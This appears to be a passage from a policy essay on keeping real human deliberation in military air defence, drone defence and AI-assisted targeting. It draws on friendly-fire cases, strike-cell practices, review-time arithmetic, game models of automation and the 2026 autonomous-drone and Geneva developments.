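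The Tornado case is therefore weak evidence for a five-second minimum, which would have expired with most of the minute left, but better evidence for a longer wait. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. Waiting would have brought new evidence, unlike watching a parked lorry from the same angle. By the board's figure, the crew could have watched the track for another 30 seconds and still fired in time if it kept behaving like a missile.

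The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the British board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the contributory factors.

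The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that over the whole campaign Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong.

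The Defense Science Board thought largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. It recommended giving operators more control, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and fixing the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. Batteries must know about the corridors for them to help. The Tornado had followed the published speed and height for its return, but the British board noted that planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered where the Patriots were.

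### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024, after attacking Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. While American jets were landing on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two of them for cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected safely. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

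According to Air Force Times (2025), commanders had switched some strike aircraft to defending against drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and labelled the two jets "unknown". Link 16, the network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew on duty didn't know the ship's IFF system wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it shortly before firing.

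Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion across the group. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 and says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It blacked out many of the inquiry's conclusions, so the public record doesn't show how well the changes address the causes.

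These accounts don't say how long the crew had to decide. If they thought the jet was a subsonic missile at the range in the earlier example, they had about 51 seconds, enough time to ask the carrier whether any aircraft were still waiting to land. Waiting without asking would probably have helped less, because the crew believed that their equipment was working and that the friendly aircraft were already on deck.

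The crew also needed a faster way to stop firing. The two launches came within about a minute of each other. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer supervising the battle from the carrier group's headquarters gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A navy could require a ship to hold fire on all unidentified aircraft as soon as anyone reports friendly fire, except for a missile that the crew has positively identified.

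### The shootdowns of 2026

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six aircrew survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. That phrase suggests a ground battery, but it could also cover a fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which three people familiar with the first accounts said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. TWZ's article on the Kuwaiti jet said this account seemed consistent with the damage to one of the F-15Es, but TWZ could not confirm it.

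*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September the Congressional Research Service still counted the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. No inquiry findings on the cause appear to be public.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drones and missiles threatened ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). An unnamed American official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it was unclear whether anything hit it directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz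 went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation was still under way on 6 December.

| Aircraft lost | Who fired | What they took it for | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot battery | Anti-radiation missile | Complete |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Patriot battery | Ballistic missile | Complete, but the Defense Science Board's full report is secret |
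| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | Cruiser | Anti-ship cruise missile | Complete, with many conclusions blacked out |
| Three US F-15Es, March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces, reportedly an F/A-18 | Not public | No published findings |
| US F-16, December 2026 | Another American aircraft | Not public | Preliminary assessment only |

Nobody has shown publicly that the people who fired in 2026 mistook a jet for a drone, or that they were short of time. If a fighter pilot did make that mistake, the pilot should have had time to check. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes ten minutes to reach a target 30 km away, and a pilot can use some of that time to fly closer and look. A pilot can also check again before each new target. If one Kuwaiti pilot shot down all three F-15Es, a check after the first might have saved the other two.

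### Who may order counter-drone fire

At bases abroad, American commanders can rely on the standing self-defence rules described earlier. Tower 22 shows that whoever is on duty at night also needs the authority to act under those rules. A commander can list the responses that the watch leader may order without asking anyone, and rehearse them.

The rules are tighter in the United States, where federal law generally treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down is a crime without special authority. Congress has granted the armed forces that authority for certain "covered" facilities. Fox News reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found unclear policies, conflicting guidance and missing approvals at many bases. According to Task & Purpose, some leaders didn't know whether their own sites were covered. Such confusion can cause accidental delay while people work out who is allowed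 to act.

In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed guidance that lets base commanders act against drones beyond the fence line and treat unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. Commanders could previously engage a drone only inside the fence line, according to Breaking Defense (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the secretaries of the armed services choose which facilities are covered, or delegate that choice to their service chiefs, and that base commanders had 60 days to issue local procedures.

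The fence-line rule had shortened the time commanders had to decide. A small drone flying at 15 metres per second reaches an aircraft parked 300 metres inside the fence in 20 seconds. Permission to act 1.5 km further out gives the commander another 100 seconds, which can be used to check with air traffic control. But wreckage may then land on neighbours instead of on the base, a risk that is hard to justify if the drone is only filming. MeriTalk reports that commanders judge a threat on the "totality of circumstances". That standard allows them to consider these factors but doesn't require it, so local procedures should specify what to check.

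In Ukraine, which faces far larger drone attacks, machines generally do the searching and people make most decisions to fire, although practice varies between units. Acoustic sensors and radars detect drones, and software combines the tracks on a shared map. A commander then assigns a mobile gun team or an interceptor drone. The interceptor's pilot flies it towards the target and identifies the target on camera. On some models, software steers the final approach once the pilot has chosen the target. Identifying the target on camera adds almost no delay, because the interceptor has to fly there anyway. Mistakes are also less likely than they would be at an American base near a busy airport, because Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civil flights since 2022.

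### Matching the response to the threat

Crews can start with responses that do little harm if the object turns out not to be a threat. They can order people to take cover while the object is still unidentified, then try jamming, and fire only if it keeps approaching. However, jamming can disrupt friendly drones and navigation, and cutting the control link won't stop a drone that is following a stored route. A crew should therefore prepare to fire while jamming, so that there is still time to shoot if jamming fails.

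How sure a crew must be before firing depends on what else the object could be. Suppose it is either an attack drone that would kill three people or a light aircraft with two on board. If all lives count equally, the crew should fire only when the chance that it is an attack drone is above 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. If the only alternative is a friendly drone, a much smaller chance is enough. Locating every crewed aircraft can therefore be more useful than identifying the object.

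| Threat | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Small drone filming a base in peacetime | The base commander decides. Track it, look for its operator and try jamming; fire only if it endangers people and the ground below is clear |
| One attack drone, with no crewed aircraft nearby | The watch leader orders people to take cover, jams and fires without further approval |
| One attack drone, with friendly aircraft nearby | Take cover and jam at once, but account for the friendly aircraft before firing |
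| Many attack drones at once | Keep crewed aircraft out of a marked zone, then approve fire on the whole group |
| Possible cruise missile while aircraft are landing | Ask the carrier who is still in the air, and prepare decoys while waiting |
| Possible anti-radiation missile | Watch the flight path for part of the window, then fire if it still fits |

Automatic fire is easiest to justify against a large group of drones in a zone without crewed aircraft, because approving each shot would let some drones through and a mistake would probably kill nobody in the air. Someone must keep track of whether the zone is still free of crewed aircraft. If a commander sends fighters into it, the batteries should return to approving each shot before the fighters arrive, and continue until a controller has accounted for every fighter.

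A crew may still have to fire at an unidentified object that is about to hit occupied buildings, but it should not make that exception merely because its IFF system gets no answer. In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the equipment that should have identified a friendly aircraft had failed, and the people relying on it did not know. A battery can check for such a failure by querying a friendly aircraft whose position it already knows, at the start of each shift and whenever a data link is restored. If the aircraft doesn't answer, the crew should stop treating a missing reply as evidence of an enemy until someone finds the fault.

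## Checking whether a required delay is kept

Testing whether people deliberate is harder than testing whether their equipment works, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer thought first. A required delay can also disappear without anyone breaking a rule. Commanders may use an exception so often that it covers most strikes, or pass authority down to someone who can decide faster. They may also give reviewers so many targets that each gets only seconds of review.

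### When the exception becomes the usual route

Suppose ordinary approval takes an hour and approval of a strike in self-defence takes five minutes. The average delay is about 55 minutes if one strike in ten is in self-defence, but 16 minutes if eight in ten are. In both cases, every strike may have the paperwork its category requires, so an inspector who looks only for missing approvals would find nothing wrong.

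In December 2021 The New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that carried out a significant part of the air war against Islamic State in Syria. People who had worked with the cell said it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. The newspaper reported that the cell eventually classified "nearly every strike" as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. This classification let the cell move quickly, with little oversight.

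Current and former officials described the deaths the cell caused as collateral damage, according to The Times of Israel's *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians*. The Pentagon ordered a new investigation of a 2019 bombing in which the cell killed dozens of civilians.

The most detailed defence is an unofficial one, the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022) by Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who used to direct strikes. It quotes the newspaper's main charges and answers them. Bryant points out that ordinary approval can take hours, days or even weeks, which is too slow for soldiers under attack. He also argues that distance from the front line doesn't matter, because an artillery piece or an approaching column of gun trucks can threaten troops from miles away.

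His third example is an enemy commander who has organised attacks before and is now coordinating more. This is a much weaker case for self-defence, because almost any enemy commander is preparing another attack. A force that accepts it could send most of its planned strikes through the fast route.

An inspector could test whether a strike was correctly classified as self-defence by checking how long the cell watched the target before firing. If the cell watched a vehicle for three hours, it probably had time to ask for ordinary approval, unless something changed just before the strike. The inspector could also look for a record of the friendly troops the strike was supposed to protect.

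### When authority moves down

Talon Anvil's strikes also needed little approval from above. The senior enlisted soldier on duty, often a sergeant, had authority to order them, according to The Week's *NYT*, a summary of the newspaper's report. Bryant denies that enlisted soldiers have ever been the final approval authority, and says a senior officer either approved each strike or delegated the decision to a subordinate commander. Written orders would show who had authority to approve strikes, and the cell's logs should show who actually approved them.

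Bryant also cites a 2018 military review of civilian casualties, which found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". This is evidence against a simple link between lower rank and worse decisions. But the word "directly" leaves open whether delegation allowed more strikes, some of which killed civilians.

Delegating approval to a lower rank can save time without weakening the check, because a lower-ranking approver may know the target better than a general does. But delegation weakens the check if it lets the person who proposes a strike also approve it, because that removes a second opinion. An inspector should therefore count how many strikes each rank approved and how often the same person proposed and approved a strike.

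### The claim of 20 seconds per target

The best-known claim about hurried review comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine on Lavender, the Israeli system that listed suspected fighters in Gaza. In the extract reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source described people as a "rubber stamp" for the machine and said they would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

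Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Washington Times (2024), and the Guardian said it had received their accounts before he published. That makes it less likely that he misquoted them, but it adds no new witnesses. The 20-second figure comes from one person describing a personal habit. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts.

The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the military also described such systems as tools for managing intelligence.

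The military's reply and the source's account could both be true, because the reply concerns what analysts must do and the source described what somebody did. A log could show which is closer to normal practice if it recorded when an analyst opened each file, what evidence the analyst looked at and when approval followed.

If the account is right, the check was poor as well as short. Fortune reports that Lavender's list held as many as 37,000 people at one point and that Israeli intelligence knew it was about 90% accurate. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake, and confirming that a target is male can't reveal that he is one of them.

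The reviews could have been longer, even with a list of that length. Twenty officers could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 39 eight-hour days. They could also have started with the men commanders most wanted to attack. An officer can check whether a man is a fighter before anyone knows where he is, which leaves only his location and the people around him to check at the last minute. RUSI suggests that the likely causes of hurried review were automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. More reviewers would reduce the fatigue, but they might not reduce the pressure much if commanders responded by asking for more targets.

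### What the tempo in Iran shows

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran between 28 February and 6 April 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That averages about one target every four minutes over the 38 days. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

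The figure of four minutes per target doesn't establish how long anyone had to review each one, because many people work at the same time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that hundreds of people could use the Maven targeting system at once (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Staff had also examined many of the targets before the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets that emerged during the fighting, LatestLY reports. The other 9,000 or so were presumably already on a list, though the Minab school shows that an old review may be of little use.

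Stanley's own figures don't settle the matter either. He said that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that it had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These seem to be different parts of the process, and neither is the time that a person spends considering one target. To find that, an inspector needs this calculation:

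minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing) ÷ (targets reviewed × reviews per target)

The table assumes that each reviewer spends eight hours a day only on reviews and that each target needs one review. The campaign averaged about 342 targets a day.

| Reviewers | Time per target on an average day | Time per target with 1,000 targets in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 s | 29 s |
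| 10 | 14 min | 4.8 min |
| 100 | 2 h 20 min | 48 min |

The average tempo could therefore allow over two hours per target or only 84 seconds, depending on the number of reviewers. The times would be shorter if reviewers also considered targets they rejected, which don't appear in a count of strikes. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander shared the reviewers' hours, each would have a third of the time.

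The step with the fewest people matters most. A hundred analysts may spend two hours on every target, but if only two officers hold engagement authority, each has to decide on 171 targets a day, which leaves less than three minutes per target in an eight-hour shift. An inspector should do the calculation separately for every step and for the busiest days.

### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). They probably spoke at the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), where the five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. In June, Human Rights Watch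 (2026) had called for human control of a system's speed and scale to keep both within people's cognitive capacities.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). His statement doesn't contradict the witnesses. Even if people approved every strike in Iran, some of them may have had too little time or information to refuse. The witnesses warned of this risk but didn't measure how often it occurred.

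Bills before Congress would give inspectors more evidence. Just Security's review of Senate proposals from May and June found that one would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions and another would require audits of high-consequence uses of AI. But none specified how much time a reviewer needs. Most of the monitoring rules covered technical failures and incidents, so they might miss cases where the software works as designed but its operators approve everything. Another bill would make a commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", so an inspector would need to know how many targets one decision covered.

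The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, would require the Pentagon to identify who authorised each use of force. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that missile defence would be exempt. The verification rule is easier to inspect than "appropriate human judgment" because an inspector can see whether the record names a second source. The inspector would still have to check that this source didn't rely on the same data as the software.

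Inspectors need records to do any of this. Tech Policy Press reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan calls for operators, commanders and lawyers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review. A force may reasonably keep such records secret during a war, but it can give them to an inspector who has a security clearance and doesn't report to the commander under review.

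### Measures of real review

Four measures would tell an inspector most about whether people are reviewing targets, though each can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of time per decision | Whether people take long enough to do the required checks | A quick approval may follow an hour of watching, and a slow one may mean that the reviewer left the desk |
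| Share of recommendations rejected | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the software | Good software gives them little to reject, and staff may drop weak cases before review |
| Share of strikes under exceptions | Whether the exception has become the usual route | A ground battle creates a real need for self-defence, and a commander can lower the share by redefining the exception |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether reviewers notice faults | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may be more careful if they expect a test |

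The inspector needs the whole distribution of review times because an average can hide rushed decisions. If reviewers approve 90 targets in five seconds each and spend ten minutes on each of another ten, the average is more than a minute. A force that locks approval for a minimum deliberation time of five seconds should also look for a cluster of approvals just after the lock opens. That would suggest that reviewers had already decided and were waiting for the lock to open.

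The share of recommendations rejected is even harder to interpret. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject ten. The first team's software is good and makes only ten faulty recommendations. Its reviewers catch nine of these and reject one sound recommendation by mistake. The second team's software is poor and makes 100 faulty recommendations. Nobody reviews the recommendations, and the team turns down ten at random because no aircraft is available.

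| | Good software, careful review | Poor software, no review |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Faulty recommendations approved | 1 | about 99 |
| Faults expected in a check of 100 approved targets | 0.1 | 10 |
| Catches expected from 50 planted errors | 45 | fewer than 1 |

The approval rate can't distinguish these teams, but either of the last two measures can. Rechecking approved targets shows how many mistakes get through, and planting errors shows whether the reviewers would stop one.

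The difference matters for a third kind of team, which has good software but doesn't review its recommendations. It would also approve about 99% of recommendations, and only about ten of them would be faulty, so its results might look acceptable for months. But if bad weather made 300 of the next 1,000 recommendations faulty, this team would approve nearly all 300, while a team that still caught nine out of ten faulty recommendations would approve 30.

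Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A force that planted errors to test its reviewers would have to take more care, because a reviewer who missed one would be approving an attack on a civilian building. The test is safest in a simulator or a copy of the live system that has no connection to weapons. The planted cases should resemble past mistakes, such as targeting a former barracks that is now a clinic, and should appear without warning during ordinary shifts.

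Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch nine out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. If they catch 45 out of 50, the range narrows to about 78–97%. The inspector must also count how many sound recommendations they reject, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by refusing everything, which would mean losing every real target.

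## Keeping deliberation when an adversary automates

Even a force that has confirmed its reviewers really deliberate may come under pressure to drop the delay when an opponent lets machines decide in a fraction of the time. The argument is that restraint by one side can't last, because if the faster side wins each exchange, the slower side must automate or lose, whatever its officers think about human judgement.

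John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a software entrepreneur, made a strong version of this argument in their 2017 essay *On Hyperwar*. They expected wars in which machines would make almost every decision. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, was more reluctant. He said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete.

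### Two versions of the same game

Suppose two forces each choose between waiting for human approval and automating. If only one automates, it gains s from being faster and the other loses s. A force that automates also loses e through its own mistakes, such as hitting friendly aircraft, killing civilians or starting a fight it didn't want. If both automate, neither is faster, so each loses e. In the table, s is 10, and the first force's result comes before the second's.

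| First force | Second force | Mistakes cost 3 | Mistakes cost 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Automates | Waits | 7, −10 | −5, −10 |
| Waits | Automates | −10, 7 | −10, −5 |
| Automates | Automates | −3, −3 | −15, −15 |

When mistakes reduce a force's payoff by 3, each force does better by automating, whether or not the other does. It gets 7 instead of 0 if the other waits, and −3 instead of −10 if the other automates. Both therefore automate and get −3, although both would get 0 if they waited. When mistakes reduce the payoff by 15, each force does better by waiting. It gets 0 instead of −5 if the other waits, and −10 instead of −15 if the other automates.

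The two columns differ only in how much harm mistakes do. In this model, a force should automate if s is greater than e and wait if s is smaller. People who say that restraint can't last assume that s is greater, which may hold for some missions but not others.

The result also depends on whose losses a commander counts. If the harm from mistakes is 15 but four-fifths of it falls on foreign civilians whom the commander ignores, the commander will count only 3 and automate. Investigations and penalties can make commanders count more of the harm.

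Mistakes may also do more damage when both sides automate, because one machine's error can set off the other. If this adds 9 to each side's losses in the first version, both get −12, and a force facing an automated opponent would do better to wait, at −10. But it would still gain 7 by automating against an opponent that waited. Each side would therefore want to automate while the other waited, so the danger of escalation doesn't guarantee restraint.

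### Sorting missions

The gain from speed is large only where the opponent's faster decisions shorten one's own decision window or let the opponent shoot first.

| Mission | Does the opponent's decision speed shorten the window? | Usual cost of a mistake | Which is probably larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Hardly, though automated planning may make more missiles arrive together | Low in cleared airspace, very high near airliners | Speed in cleared airspace, mistakes near airliners |
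| Duels between drones | Yes | A drone, if no crewed aircraft are nearby | Speed |
| Strikes on mobile launchers | Somewhat, if launchers leave sooner | Possibly a family | Depends on how long launchers stay |
| Strikes on people or buildings | Usually not | Often many civilians | Mistakes |

A missile defence crew has seven seconds to respond to a supersonic missile, whether an officer or a program decided to launch it. The crew therefore needs an automatic mode even against an enemy whose officers approve every launch.

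The argument for automation is strongest for drone duels. Suppose two armed drones approach each other at 50 metres per second each, and either can hit the other from 300 metres. If one fires after 0.2 seconds and the other waits two seconds for its operator, the second will probably never fire. But if the operator can identify the enemy drone a kilometre away, they have seven seconds to approve the attack before either drone is in range. In 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced American F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The result supports automating duels, although the AI had perfect information about the other aircraft's position.

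When the targets are mobile launchers, an opponent's speed matters if it shortens the time the launchers stay in place. If the mean stay falls from ten minutes to five, a 75-second check lets about 22% of them leave instead of 12%. The cell should then check faster or move its weapons closer, but it can usually still do some checking. In the earlier example, the best decision time was still about 21 seconds when vehicles stayed for only a minute on average.

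The time available to review a strike depends on how long the target will stay in place, not on how fast the enemy chooses its own targets. A person may leave within minutes, but a building stays where it is. A force can often carry out more strikes by adding reviewers, without shortening each review, which addresses the objection from advocates of speed that a slower campaign gives the enemy more time to attack.

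### Accidental escalation

Fast automated systems may also start or widen a fight that neither government wants. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He compares it to May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices collapsed, then largely recovered, within minutes. Nobody can halt a battle for both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading. The 2010 crash is evidence that automated systems can interact badly at speed, but not of how often weapons would do so.

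Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that testing may not prevent an accidental exchange of fire, because two hostile forces can't test their secret systems against each other before a crisis. If their swarms are close together, one might mistake a glint of sunlight for a missile's exhaust and fire, and the other might fire back within seconds.

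Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment described earlier, is more cautious in *When speed kills* (2019). He argues that fear of losing quickly could push governments to strike first or give machines more control. But he also points out that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid weapons they can't control, and that uncertainty about what AI can do makes it hard to predict what will happen.

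*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which players managed a crisis in East Asia, with several countries relying heavily on automated systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. One game can't show how likely this is in a real crisis, but it shows how people can lose control without anyone choosing to escalate.

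A force can reduce this danger even if its opponent has automated. Suppose two sides' armed drones meet 1,000 times a year, and each automated drone has a one in 10,000 chance of firing by mistake at each meeting. If both sides automate, the chance of at least one mistaken shot is about 18%, and the other side's drones will probably return fire. If only one side automates, the chance is about 10%, and a person on the other side decides how to respond. If that person holds fire nine times out of ten, the chance of an exchange of fire falls to about 1%. Leaving the decision to a person helps little if the force can't survive the first shot, but a force can usually bear the loss of one drone.

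In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American researcher Elsa Kania reports that some Chinese military writers expect combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. But Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that many Chinese defence experts doubt whether military AI will be reliable and worry about escalation.

China officially supports human control but defines unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks lists their features, which include having no human control throughout their operation and being impossible to stop. If a weapon must have all the listed features to count as unacceptable, one that fires within milliseconds but has an off switch would be acceptable.

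### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. It crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer's New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, first reported that no person was guiding it. Human operators had sent the drone to that petrol station. Ukrainian officers and drone experts said that once there, it selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks.

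The drones investigators examined had cameras but no antennas. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), a summary of the same article, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Ukrainian officials said they had read the code and found which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two other recovered drones contained its Jetson Orin computer, which costs a few hundred dollars.

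Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts working with them, and Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence is strong that Russia was flying drones over the city without operators, and somewhat weaker about how this drone behaved in its last seconds. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

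Faster decisions gained Russia nothing here, because a petrol station doesn't move and operators could have studied it for a week. A pilot with a video link might have seen people running and turned the drone aside. In *Faster, not wiser*, the law professor Moffett (2026) accepts that the civilians weren't the target but argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.

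The case also shows how little "human judgement" may require. At the Geneva talks, Israel's delegate said people might exercise it by designing a system, choosing its settings, planning the mission and deciding to switch it on, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, whoever chose the petrol station may have exercised judgement, even though nobody watched the attack. The Red Cross's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature would have ruled the station out as a target.

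Russia may have had other reasons to remove the operator. Drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and an autonomous drone doesn't need a pilot. It also sends no radio signal, so conventional drone detectors may miss it, as Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* three days before the deaths. If losing the signal cuts the detection range for the slow drone in the earlier example from 10 km to 4 km, the crew has 28 seconds to decide instead of 148. The defenders could recover some of that time with more radars or acoustic sensors.

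Jamming is another reason to automate. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes the Bumblebee, a Ukrainian drone that can finish its attack after jamming has cut it off from its pilot. In most such drones, AI takes over only after a person has picked the target. A force that wants to keep a person in control throughout the attack can connect the pilot to the drone by fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming and already used by both sides. The cable limits where the drone can go, but it preserves human approval without slowing the attack.

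Russia and Ukraine are both automating further. Khomenko's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* describes an earlier Russian model that first appeared in strikes on Sumy in February 2025. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* reports a Ukrainian night attack in which three drones set the timing of their strikes among themselves. Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths by late August.

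Survival and ethics don't always conflict, although UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents Ukraine's choice as one between them. Some experts told Kramer that AI should eventually be compulsory in weapons, because an artillery shell can't see what it is about to hit. That is a good argument for giving a shell the ability to abort its attack, but a weaker one for removing a pilot who can already see the target.

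### What states agreed in November 2026

An agreement could help both sides avoid the outcome in which both automate and both lose. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva that month, after their experts had produced a report that included no minimum time for a decision. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028.

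Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by two o'clock on the last morning the plan had shrunk to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 the text no longer included prohibitions and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

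The group of experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Jurist. The United States had preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate. Because decisions need consensus, any country that expects to gain from faster weapons can block limits on them.

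The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days before the Geneva conference ended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then described the agreement more narrowly, as applying to "major military actions". The narrower version would probably not cover a drone duel or a single interception. It might also allow a general to approve an operation in the morning and let machines choose targets for the rest of the day.

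China's published account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". The article mentions neither weapons nor a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. On the day of the meeting, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

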